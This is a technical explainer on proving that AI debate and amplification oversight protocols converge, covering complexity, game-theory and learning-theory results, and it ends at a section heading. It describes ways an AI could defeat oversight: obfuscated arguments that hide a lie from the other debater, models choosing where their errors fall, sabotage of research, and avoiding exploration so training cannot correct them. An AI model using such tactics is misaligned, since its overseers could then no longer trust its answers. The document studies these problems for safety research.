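# Proving that AI debate, amplification and oversight protocols converge: tools from complexity theory, game theory and learning theory

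## What has to be proved when an oversight protocol is said to converge

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check directly. Developers train models by rewarding good outputs, but for the hardest tasks no person can tell good outputs from bad ones unaided. An oversight protocol is a set of rules for getting AI systems to help with that judgement. The rules specify who says what, which parts a human judge inspects and how the verdict determines the reward. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. In amplification, copies of a model answer the parts of a hard question, and the next model is trained on the combined answer. Researchers hope that training under such a protocol converges to correct answers. Convergence in this sense involves three different mathematical claims, and it is easy to mistake a proof of one for a proof of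 all three.

### Why people cannot label every answer

A person can supervise a task by demonstrating it or by scoring the result. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot that does a backflip. A person may be unable to steer the robot through the movement but still be able to see whether it worked. For some tasks neither method works. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) lists economic policy and the security of a large computer network as tasks "beyond human scale", which one person can neither perform nor understand well enough to judge. Waiting for results helps little, since an economic policy may take years to show its effect. People usually use a measurable proxy instead, but a model that optimises a proxy hard enough can drift away from the goal. For example, an assistant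 rewarded for reported user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Debate rests on the idea that if an answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, a second AI system could point it out. The criticism may also be flawed, so the first system replies, and so on until the dispute comes down to something the judge can settle. In the version of Irving and colleagues, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the winner. Training pushes each system to maximise its probability of winning. After training, users need only the opening answer, so nobody has to run the debate. The full argument for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. A debate follows a single path through it, and that path is good evidence about the tree only if both debaters are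 strong.

In amplification, a human expert H receives a question, puts a series of subquestions to a model X, and composes an answer from X's replies. Christiano and colleagues call this combined system Amplify^H(X) and train X to predict its output. At first X answers at random, so H has to answer without its help. Once X can copy H's simple answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those too, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, X comes to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H. Training uses no external measure of a good answer, so the only standard is how H splits questions and combines the replies.

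### Three claims in one word

An equilibrium of a debate is a pair of strategies, one per debater, such that neither debater gains by changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. With that term, the three claims are:

- the equilibrium claim: when both debaters play an equilibrium, the answer that wins is correct;
- the training claim: the training algorithm, with the time and computing power actually available, brings the models to an equilibrium or close to one;
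- the deployment claim: the trained model then answers correctly on the inputs that matter, including inputs that training never covered.

The same division applies to amplification, with a fixed point in place of the equilibrium. A fixed point is a model X that already gives the same answers as Amplify^H(X), so further training changes nothing.

Irving and colleagues treated equilibrium and training as separate questions from the beginning. They hoped that both agents tell the truth in all Nash equilibria. They separately hoped that some version of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's parameters, can find approximate equilibria and stay near them. They worried that agents might not stay near equilibrium because they might learn honesty, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest fluctuation.

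One of their examples, counting primes, shows how one claim can hold without another. Alice states how many primes a range of numbers contains, and how many lie in each half. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes, Alice splits that half in the same way, and so on until the judge tests a single number. Suppose the range is 1 to 16, which contains six primes, and Alice claims seven. Her counts for the halves must add up to seven, so she might correctly say four from 1 to 8 and falsely say three from 9 to 16, where there are only two (11 and 13). Bob picks the upper half. After three more splits, with Bob following the false count each time, Alice has to claim that a number such as 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't. If she had claimed six and split it truthfully, she would have won whichever halves Bob picked. So the equilibrium claim holds for ranges of any size, with a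 judge who only adds, subtracts and tests one number.

Suppose that Bob, early in training, picks halves at random, and that the range has 2^30 numbers, about a billion. Alice can confine her error to one half at every split, so Bob traces it to the end in only about one in a billion debates. She wins almost every debate whether her count is true or false, so her reward hardly depends on honesty, and Bob almost never receives a reward to learn from. Training can stay in this state however long it runs, even though the equilibrium claim is true.

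Suppose instead that training succeeds, and both models play perfectly on every range up to a million. If a user then asks about a range near a trillion, the deployment claim may fail even though the training claim holds, because no reward ever depended on such a question. The deployment claim may also fail on a range that appeared in training. If one training question in ten thousand concerns a particular range, a model that is wrong only about that range loses at most a ten-thousandth of its expected reward, which an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of one in a thousand allows.

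Whether the winning answer is correct also depends on the judge. A judge who relies on Fermat's primality test to base 2 will accept 341 (11 × 31) as prime, and then the winning count of primes is wrong even at equilibrium.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) start from the gap between equilibrium and training. They argue that most earlier theory explains how a judge can check what a model has learned, but not how the model learns it. A winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. They support this with a game that has one question and four possible judges, where the debaters do not know which judge they face. Both debaters can be optimal by a worst-case standard from the earlier literature and still give at least T/4 wrong answers in expectation over T rounds.

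### Which field proves what

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, is the main tool for the equilibrium claim. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough limit on what is feasible, and they usually model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that such an algorithm can check. One example is whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, which may be hard to find but is easy to check. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It contains all of NP, as well as questions such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

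In Irving and colleagues' analogy, a judge who inspects one model's answer can supervise questions in NP, while a judge of a debate with polynomially many turns can supervise all of PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. They stress that these are analogies, because they do not expect a trainable model to solve every problem in PSPACE.

An oracle is a source that an algorithm can query but not look inside. In debate theory it stands for human judgement, which nobody can write out as a program. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use oracles to turn a debate into a family of games, one for each input x. A strategy is an algorithm with access to the oracle. If the debaters choose strategies A and B, the first receives the probability u(A, B) that the verifier (the judge, in their terms) accepts, and the second receives 1 − u(A, B).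 One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game, up to a constant that affects nobody's choices. An equilibrium is then a pair (A\*, B\*) such that, for every alternative A and B,

u(A, B\*) ≤ u(A\*, B\*) ≤ u(A\*, B).

In an approximate equilibrium, each inequality may fail by a small amount. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over strategies. Some games have no equilibrium without mixed strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Debate can also need mixed strategies when turns are simultaneous, or when models' limited capacity makes a game with no hidden information behave like one with hidden information.

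These definitions come from game theory, which bears on both the equilibrium claim and the training claim. A theorem about one kind of equilibrium may not carry over to another, such as a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits first. Some kinds are also much easier to compute than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds research in this area, has published lists of open problems by discipline. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes the question of whether debate would have different equilibria if limited reasoners were modelled in some way other than by limiting their computation. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* covers when protocols have desirable equilibria, when that is provably impossible, and how to bound the error.

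Learning theory comes in at the training claim and stays for the deployment claim. Its central quantity here is regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. For a debater that played a₁, …, a_T against b₁, …, b_T,

R_T = max_a Σ u(a, b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t).

Classic results cited by Lechner and colleagues show that if average regret, R_T/T, goes to zero for both players of a repeated zero-sum game, their time-averaged play converges to an equilibrium. These results apply to the average over the whole run, but developers usually deploy the last model. Regret bounds also limit a learner's average loss over a stream of new inputs, but UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that single errors could still occur.

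Researchers disagree about how much complexity theory can contribute. Lechner and colleagues doubt that an AI system's advantage over people is mainly computational. On a widely held thesis, a (possibly quantum) Turing machine can efficiently simulate any physical computer, so even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. A system that appears to do so, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, has probably learned something about the inputs that occur in nature. If they are right, the theorem should specify the distribution of inputs. Complexity results would still have a narrower use in describing what a weak judge can check, however the debaters acquired their skill.

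### Asymptotic guarantees and the debate safety case

UK AISI's alignment team built its 2025 research programme on this division. In its May 2025 agenda, the team proposes "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process with enough resources (good human data, training time, network capacity) yields a system with some specified property. Separate theoretical and empirical evidence then has to show that the process really converges. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the team's plans, Pfau presents this as a middle way between test sets, which cannot cover every case in advance, and a full proof that a model meets its specification on every input, which looks too hard.

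The team did not claim to be close. In some debate games, honesty is intractably harder than deception because of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Even if that were solved, UK AISI expects guarantees only of a success rate of 1 − ε for some small ε. Standard learning theory treats the failures as random draws from the data, but a capable model might choose when to fail. One random error in ten thousand is tolerable for many purposes, but one chosen by the model may not be tolerable at all. UK AISI lists this problem separately from scalable oversight on its research funding page.

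Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would look like in full. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical agent that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper, after which its operators reset the datacentre. The developer has to defend four claims:

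1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past ε, which is somewhat larger than ε′.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

Item 1 is the training claim, item 2 is the equilibrium claim, and the deployment claim takes up the other two.

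For item 1, Buhl and colleagues mean an equilibrium over whole models, in which neither debater could raise its expected payoff by becoming a different model. They ask for a proof that an efficient pair of models at equilibrium exists. They also ask for evidence that training has settled at a local equilibrium, which diminishing returns in training can provide. The argument must then show that this local equilibrium is an approximate global one, and they offer little support for that step. Stackelberg equilibria can be computed in polynomial time when the game is written out as a table, but debate is not written out in that form. They guess that the main danger comes from models that avoid exploring well-rewarded strategies so that training will not reinforce those strategies. They call this mostly a hunch and give no evidence for it.

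Item 2 relies on an imaginary computation M, too large to run, which expands every argument and counterargument and calls a (simulated) human judge at the end of every path. The developer must prove that debate at equilibrium gives the same outputs as a slightly perturbed M, and must then argue that slightly perturbed outputs of M are mostly true. A theorem can establish the first claim, but the second depends partly on people. Random errors by judges should average out over training, but systematic errors will not, and Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts.

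Item 3 relies on training that continues during use. Let d be the most that any single decision can cost, k the delay before retraining and T the number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall against an aligned system is of order dk√T, so the shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. With errors at rate ε′, the bound becomes

O(dk√T + dε′T),

and the second term grows in step with T. More deployment does not average it away. That is why item 4 is needed. It rests on a count: if sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, the developer must show that a run of n actions with error rate ε is very unlikely to contain Z of them. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001 the expected number of errors is already ten, so a Z of five would sink the argument. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error, as if an adversary had picked it, and they admit that the count breaks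 down if separate runs can coordinate.

They do not think that anyone can yet make a strong argument along these lines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) later raised an objection from safety engineering. It finds that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after it has been developed, whereas established industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Retraining during deployment answers part of this objection. However, a convergence theorem does not show which hazards to look for, and it can only be one of several pieces of evidence in a safety case.

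### What a complete proof must state

Someone who claims that a protocol converges should be able to fill in six items.

- The judge. Is it a polynomial-time algorithm, a human oracle or a learned model? How often does it err, are the errors systematic, and do the debaters know its rule in advance?
- The strategy sets, separately for each player. A theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power does not cover neural networks of a fixed size, and some protocols need one debater to have more computing power than the other.
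- The input distribution. Some theorems hold for every input and others on average over a distribution, which may differ from the one in deployment. For amplification, Christiano and colleagues point out that it must also cover every subquestion that arises along the way.
- The equilibrium: which kind, how approximate, and local or global. It makes a great difference whether all equilibria give correct answers or the proof only establishes that one good equilibrium exists.
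- The training algorithm, with the number of steps it needs and what exactly converges, the last model or the average of play. Many guarantees also assume a convex objective, one without misleading local optima, and neural networks do not satisfy that.
- The error tolerance ε and its unit, which may be a fraction of inputs, an expected loss or a number of mistakes. The proof's author should add whether a model could choose where its errors fall, and how many errors the deployment can absorb.

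## Proving that the correct answer wins when debaters have unlimited computing power

Complexity theorists had most of the tools for the equilibrium claim decades before anyone proposed debate as a way to train AI. They asked what a weak but reliable party can learn from a strong party that it has no reason to trust. The weak party, the verifier, runs in polynomial time and may flip coins that nobody else can predict. The strong party, the prover, has unlimited computing power and tries to make the verifier accept a claim whether or not the claim is true. A protocol between them is an interactive proof if it has two properties:

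- completeness: when the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol convinces the verifier;
- soundness: when the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with some small probability.

### What one untrusted prover can prove

IP is the class of questions that have interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. If the verifier tossed no coins, the prover could predict every question and write down the whole conversation as a single proof, so IP would be no larger than NP. Shamir used a technique from Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan to prove that, with coin tosses, IP = PSPACE.

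One direction of the proof is short. A machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and compute the prover's best chance of success, so IP cannot exceed PSPACE. The other direction turns logic into arithmetic. Take the formula

φ(x, y, z) = (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "a and b" by ab, "a or b" by a + b − ab, and "not a" by 1 − a. The formula becomes the polynomial

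P(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(y + z − yz)(1 − yz).

Adding up P over all eight assignments of 0 and 1 gives the number of assignments that satisfy φ, which is three. Suppose the prover claims four. The verifier asks for the sum over y and z only, leaving x as a variable. The true answer is the polynomial x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to three. The prover needs values that add up to four, so it has to send a false polynomial, such as 2x + 1. Both parties calculate modulo a prime, say 101. The verifier picks a random x between 0 and 100 and asks the prover to defend the value there. The two polynomials agree only at x = 0, so this choice hides the lie with probability 1/101. If the verifier picks x = 5, the prover has to defend the value 11 when the true value is 6, and the verifier repeats the procedure for y and then z. Finally, the verifier computes P at the chosen point itself. Two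 different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. Here the degrees in x, y and z are 1, 3 and 2, so the lie goes undetected through all three rounds with probability at most 6/101. A larger prime makes this probability negligible.

Shamir's proof extends this to formulas with quantifiers. For example, it replaces "for all x" with the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1. Each such product can double the degree, so the proof also needs a way to keep degrees low.

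The drawback of this method for scalable oversight is that the verifier needs a formula it can turn into a polynomial. Without the polynomial, it could not have caught the lie by asking about x = 5, which has no meaning in the original formula. Human judgement enters debate theory only as an oracle, and the proof of IP = PSPACE breaks down for computations that consult one. Adding a second prover removes the need for the algebra.

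### How quantifiers become turns in a debate

PSPACE has another description, which Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, credit to Chandra and colleagues' work of 1981 on alternation. Its questions are those of who wins a two-person game in which both players see everything and the game has polynomial length. Irving and colleagues built their debate theorem on this description. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that outputs true or false. If Alice makes one statement x about a question q and H checks it, the debate answers questions of the form "there exists x such that H(q, x)", and these make up NP. If Bob may reply with y, the form becomes "there exists x such that for all y, H(q, x, y)", which takes in harder questions. Each further turn adds a quantifier and moves up one level of what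 theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. This leads to the theorem behind their analogy between debate and PSPACE:

*For any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many turns, solves the problem.*

The proof has to fit a very long computation into a short debate. A machine with polynomial memory may run for 2^k steps, where k is polynomial in the length of the question. It gets from state c to state c′ in 2^k steps if and only if there is a midpoint state m that it reaches from c in 2^(k−1) steps and from which it reaches c′ in another 2^(k−1). So Alice names m and Bob chooses which half to dispute. After k rounds the dispute concerns a single step, which the judge checks. Conversely, a machine can work out who wins any such debate by exploring the tree of moves one path at a time, which takes only polynomial memory. Public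 debates of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can therefore decide only problems in PSPACE.

The formula φ can serve as a small debate. Alice claims that there exists x such that for all y there exists z with φ(x, y, z) true, and Bob denies it. Alice sets x, Bob sets y, Alice sets z, and the judge evaluates φ once. Four of the possible games are:

| Alice: x | Bob: y | Alice: z | x or y | y or z | not y or not z | Winner |
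|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true | true | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | true | true | true | Alice |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | false | true | true | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | true | true | true | Alice |

Alice's claim is true, and she can force a win by playing x = 1 and then choosing z opposite to y. If she opens with x = 0, Bob can beat her with y = 0, but she still wins if he mistakenly plays y = 1.

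If the quantifiers are reordered, Alice claims that there exist x and z such that the formula holds for all y. She now has to choose z before she sees y, so Bob sets y equal to z, which makes one of the last two conditions false. He wins every time, which is the correct result because the new claim is false. With 100 variables, the judge would still read only 100 values and evaluate one formula, although the full tree has 2^100 endings.

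### Two servers and 1,024 steps

The midpoint argument is also a practical way to check computation done by someone else. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed it in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A weak client gives the same program to several servers and is guaranteed the correct output if at least one of them is honest, even if the client doesn't know which.

Suppose the program takes 1,024 steps and one of two servers goes wrong at step 700. The servers start from the same state and report different results. The client, acting as referee, asks both for their state after step 512. They agree, so the error comes later. They disagree after step 768, so the error lies between steps 512 and 768. The referee then asks about steps 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. The ten queries show that the servers agree about the state after step 699 and disagree about the state after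 step 700. The referee runs step 700 itself and sees which server is wrong.

A dishonest server may lie about the states in between, but this doesn't help it. The referee always has one point where the servers agree and a later point where they disagree. Any state they agree on is correct, because the honest server reported it, so running one step from it must give the honest server's next state. The referee needs 20 queries for a program of a million steps and 30 for one of a billion.

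A state can fill gigabytes, so the servers send hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. The protocol assumes that nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash. A server with unlimited computing power could find them, so unlike the debate theorem, this guarantee covers only servers with limited computing power. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also give a one-round protocol without that assumption, but it applies only to computations that can run largely in parallel.

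Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, applied refereed delegation to the training of neural networks. Their referee finds the first training step where two providers' results differ, then the single operation within it, such as one matrix multiplication, where they diverge. Computing that operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The theorem assumes that two honest providers get identical results, and much of their work went into ensuring this. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. They wrote a software library that fixes the order, with an overhead of around 60 per cent when training or running a Llama model with a billion parameters.

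Chance events cause a similar problem in debate. Irving and colleagues point out that if every step of a simulation involves some randomness, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. The theorem holds again if the question fixes all the random numbers in advance, but they doubt that practical agents could learn to play that version.

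Bisection can also help a learner who can check very few answers directly. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a learner who must choose the more accurate of two opaque models, such as two predictors of how proteins interact, when checking a single prediction takes a laboratory experiment. Two competing provers make claims about sums over all possible inputs, and the learner settles their disputes by bisection, as in the prime-counting debate. This lets the learner draw a trustworthy random sample of the inputs on which the models disagree. In the simplest setting, the learner needs only one experiment to pick, almost certainly, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any ε > 0 chosen in advance. With a single prover, comparable accuracy would require the true answer for almost every input.

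### From one honest prover to an equilibrium

These results about servers and learners all assume that one prover is honest. In a debate, both players simply want to win. If the game is zero-sum, it takes only one line to get from the first situation to the second. Suppose the first player has the correct claim, and the honest strategy A_h wins with probability at least 1 − β against every opponent. In an equilibrium (A\*, B\*) the first player cannot gain by switching to A_h, so

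u(A\*, B\*) ≥ u(A_h, B\*) ≥ 1 − β.

The correct side therefore wins at least that often in every equilibrium, whatever the players' motives. The same argument applies to the second player. It fails if the players can share their winnings, because the game is then no longer zero-sum. The argument also applies only to the verdict. A player whose position is lost gets the same reward whatever it says, so it can make any number of false statements in equilibrium.

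Some practical evidence supports this step. Canetti and colleagues report that a commercial application uses one of the delegation protocols to pay competing agents so that telling the truth is profitable. But those agents dispute ordinary computations, where honesty only requires running the program.

### What private questions add

In the debates described so far, each player sees everything the other says. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced refereed games, in which the judge questions the two provers separately. In 1997, Feige and Kilian worked out what the judge can decide with this privacy, and Kol and Raz (2014) summarise their results in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*. A single round of private questions is enough for all of PSPACE, for which a public debate needs polynomially many turns. Polynomially many private rounds are enough for all of EXP, the questions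 that an algorithm can decide in exponential time, even if it needs exponential memory. EXP includes perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board with no limit on the length of the game. Theorists believe that EXP is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

Kol and Raz show that protocols with more rounds can use less communication. For a circuit of size s and depth d (the longest chain of gates from input to output), an r-round protocol exchanges about d^(1/r) bits, times a factor polynomial in log s. Ignoring that factor, a circuit of depth 10,000 takes 10,000 bits in one round, 100 in two rounds and 10 in four.

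Feige and Kilian's result assumes that the provers have no contact with each other, which is a problem for AI debaters. They are often copies of one model, and Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations so that it can notice deliberate lies more easily. Sharing activations would violate Feige and Kilian's assumption, but the theorem about public debate would still hold because its players hide nothing from each other.

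### Cross-examination and how much a judge must read

Bisection takes one round per halving, and Alice can adapt each midpoint to Bob's earlier choices. Cross-examination needs only one exchange. Alice writes down every step of her computation, Bob names one step that he disputes, and the judge checks it. If there are 1,024 steps, Bob needs ten bits to name one. Alice has to write much more than in bisection, but she commits to all of it before Bob chooses.

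*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-examination to study how little a judge has to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a function f, DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still decide f(x) correctly, provided the side with the correct answer plays well. The count includes bits of the question x and of the transcript, which can be any length.

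Suppose a circuit with s gates computes f, and each gate has two inputs. Alice, who claims that f(x) = 0, writes down the value of every gate. Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or to the output gate if its value is 1. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means, then reads the value of that gate and of its two inputs. Hence

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3,

which comes to 13 bits for 1,024 gates. For shallow circuits a different debate may be cheaper. The players walk down from the output to a single input bit, taking turns to choose the next gate, and the judge reads at most one bit more than the depth of the circuit.

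The main result comes from applying cross-examination to the judge's own work. By the 2018 theorem, a polynomial-time judge is enough for any question in PSPACE. Such a judge corresponds to a circuit of polynomial size m. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out everything this circuit would compute, and Bob points to one gate. A new judge, who checks only that gate, reads log₂ m + 3 bits, which is O(log n) because m is polynomial in n, the length of the question. Conversely, a judge who reads O(log n) bits can look at only polynomially many positions, so a polynomial-size table can describe everything the judge does, and a shorter debate can leave out the rounds the judge never consults. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the functions with DQC(f) = O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length advice string that may depend on the length of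 the question but not on the question itself.

As an example, they estimate that for a question of a million bits the judge would read around 20 bits, however complex the problem is. This is too optimistic as a general figure, because 20 is the base-2 logarithm of a million, which corresponds to the lower bound. The upper bound depends on m, the size of the original judge's circuit. If n is the length of the question, the upper bound is 43 bits when m = n² and 63 bits when m = n³, which is still very little to read.

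The lower bound follows from counting the positions a judge could read. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, those positions must include all n, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. A judge who chooses positions at random and may err a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

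Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that a judge who flips O(log n) coins can decide any question in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. This older theorem does not contradict the result above, because it counts only bits of the debate and lets the judge read the question in full. Researchers are still reducing the number of coins. In *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026), the verifier follows a simulated machine with several reading heads. It secretly picks one head at random, tracks only that head, and rejects if the prover misreports what the head reads. It then repeats the run with new random choices, because it would have missed a lie about any other head.

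Brown-Cohen and colleagues also explain why better lower bounds will be hard to find. If someone proved that DQC(f) ≥ log₂ n + 6 for some function f in NP, the upper bound log₂ s + 3 would imply that s ≥ 8n, so every circuit for f would need at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit function of this kind is about 5n, and complexity theorists have found it very hard to improve. Nobody knows an efficiently computable function that needs much more than log₂ n bits of reading, but this is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

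### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume optimal play, and small error rates add up over a long debate. In a dispute over 2^30 steps, Bob has to choose the right half 30 times in a row. If he does so with probability 0.99 each time, he reaches the false step in only 74 per cent of debates, and a lying Alice wins the rest. Irving and colleagues hoped that players close to optimal would sometimes miss arguments without trying to mislead the judge, but they admitted this was "far from a solid argument".

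They also assume that the judge never errs on the final step. Under cross-examination the judge decides very little, but the whole verdict depends on that decision. If a judge misjudges one step in a thousand at random, a computation of 1,024 steps has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one misjudged step, and a strong liar will try to steer the dispute there. Bounding the damage from such errors takes separate theorems. More encouragingly, the judge may not have to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues describe a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that is settled by checking whether one line follows from three others. Someone who knows no category theory could check that inference. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether real people do this reliably is an empirical question.

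To reduce the judge's reading to O(log n) bits, Alice also has to write out the judge's computation. She can do this for a known circuit, but not for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose computation nobody can inspect, including large language models, among their open problems.

Finally, the theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power to find a winning strategy. In the three-variable debate, Alice could search all eight endings. With 100 variables, she might have to search 2^100 endings, and no known algorithm avoids an exponential search in the worst case. Canetti and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that the provers in refereed learning also need exponential time in general, because a faster protocol would solve problems that theorists believe are exponentially hard. Doubly-efficient debate limits the work that an honest debater has to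 do, but it is still unknown whether O(log n) bits are enough for a judge when the debaters' computing power is limited.

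## Proving it for debaters with limited computing power

In the 2018 theorem, the player with the true claim wins because it can always find the right move. If Alice gives a false state for the midpoint of a computation of 2^100 steps, Bob disputes the half that contains the error. To do this reliably, he has to know the true state at the midpoint. A trained model can do only a limited amount of computation per move, so it may be able to tell that a conclusion is false without being able to locate the error. It then has to guess which half to dispute.

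The game is still unfair when both debaters have the same computing limit. A liar only has to write an argument that contains an error, while the opponent has to find the error, which may take exponentially longer.

### Obfuscated arguments

This problem turned up in debates between people, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). The debaters argued about physics questions in front of judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to cheat. They introduced a fixed format of claims and objections to stop debaters from dodging questions. They dealt with ambiguous wording by adding a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate and had to explain what a statement meant. One tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument,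 still worked after all these changes.

Their example from formal logic shows how to build one. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement G that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues that G is true and that G implies F. Exactly one of these two steps is false (the second if G is true, the first if it isn't). If Bob doesn't know whether G is true, he can't tell which step to attack. Alice can defend each step the same way, using a new statement, which gives four steps with one of them false, then eight, and so on. After 20 rounds there are about a million steps, and Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the false one.

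Barnes and Christiano also give an example about factoring. Both debaters can know that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge, is composite without knowing any of its factors. To take a smaller number, if 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem 2^90 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A test of this kind takes only about two thousand squarings for RSA-2048.

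Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. She picks a number X so that a factor seems equally likely to lie below it or above it, and argues that there is none in either interval. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the interval and find a factor after about 1,024 halvings, since a composite number has a factor no larger than its square root. Bob argues that a primality test gives the answer "composite" and that the test is reliable. Alice can reply that some step in his proof must be wrong, though she cannot say which. A judge who checks a few steps of each argument will almost certainly find no error in either.

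Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. Bob could probably convince the judge that checking a primality test is much easier than factoring, so Alice's failure to find a mistake would count against her, but Bob's would not count against him. They saw no such difference in the physics debates. The honest arguments were also long, with around 30 statements before half the tree was complete, and a single error could invalidate the whole argument. At the final statements, the debaters might disagree only over whether something was 96 per cent or nearly 100 per cent certain. Judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which is probably too much to ask.

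An honest expert may sense that an argument was built to confuse, and one reader suggested debating that suspicion. The reply was that the expert's reason may be a feeling, gained from many physics problems, that a certain approach makes things messy, and debate conveys such reasons poorly. This evidence comes from physics debates on a small number of questions, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the formal-logic construction does not depend on those debates.

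Barnes and Christiano conclude that, if honest debaters run in polynomial time, debate can establish only answers to questions in a class called MA. For these questions, every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time checker with access to random numbers can verify. MA is believed to be far smaller than PSPACE.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Doubly-efficient debate is a way to get a guarantee within this limit. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the debaters must argue about a procedure M that everyone knows in advance. M might be a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as a plan for reviewing medical studies. Some steps follow a mechanical rule, and others require a human to answer a yes-or-no question z. The human is represented by an oracle O, and O(z) is the answer.

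When the judge queries the oracle O, a real person has to answer, but when a debater queries it, the debater predicts what a person would say, using what it has learned in training. So only the judge's queries take human time, and the debaters can misreport theirs. After training, no human takes part, and users accept Alice's output unless Bob objects.

Let T be the number of steps M takes. A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only time polynomial in T and the judge needs far fewer than T steps. "Doubly" refers to the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must also win against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power.

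The deterministic version that takes the least work uses cross-examination, as in the previous section: Bob points to one step of Alice's written record. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages and is acceptable only if an expert would approve every one. Alice says it is acceptable and writes down the verdict she predicts for each passage, but the expert would reject passage 7,312. Bob makes his own 10,000 predictions, finds the first place where his record differs from Alice's, and identifies it in 14 bits. The expert then reads only that passage. An expert who read 100 passages at random without Bob's help would miss the bad one 99 times out of 100.

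Bob can always find the error because M fixes the form of Alice's argument. For RSA-2048, M would be a primality test. If Alice claims that the number is prime, she has to write out a run of that test, and Bob finds the false step by running the test himself. She cannot use her argument about two intervals, because it isn't a run of M.

### When people disagree

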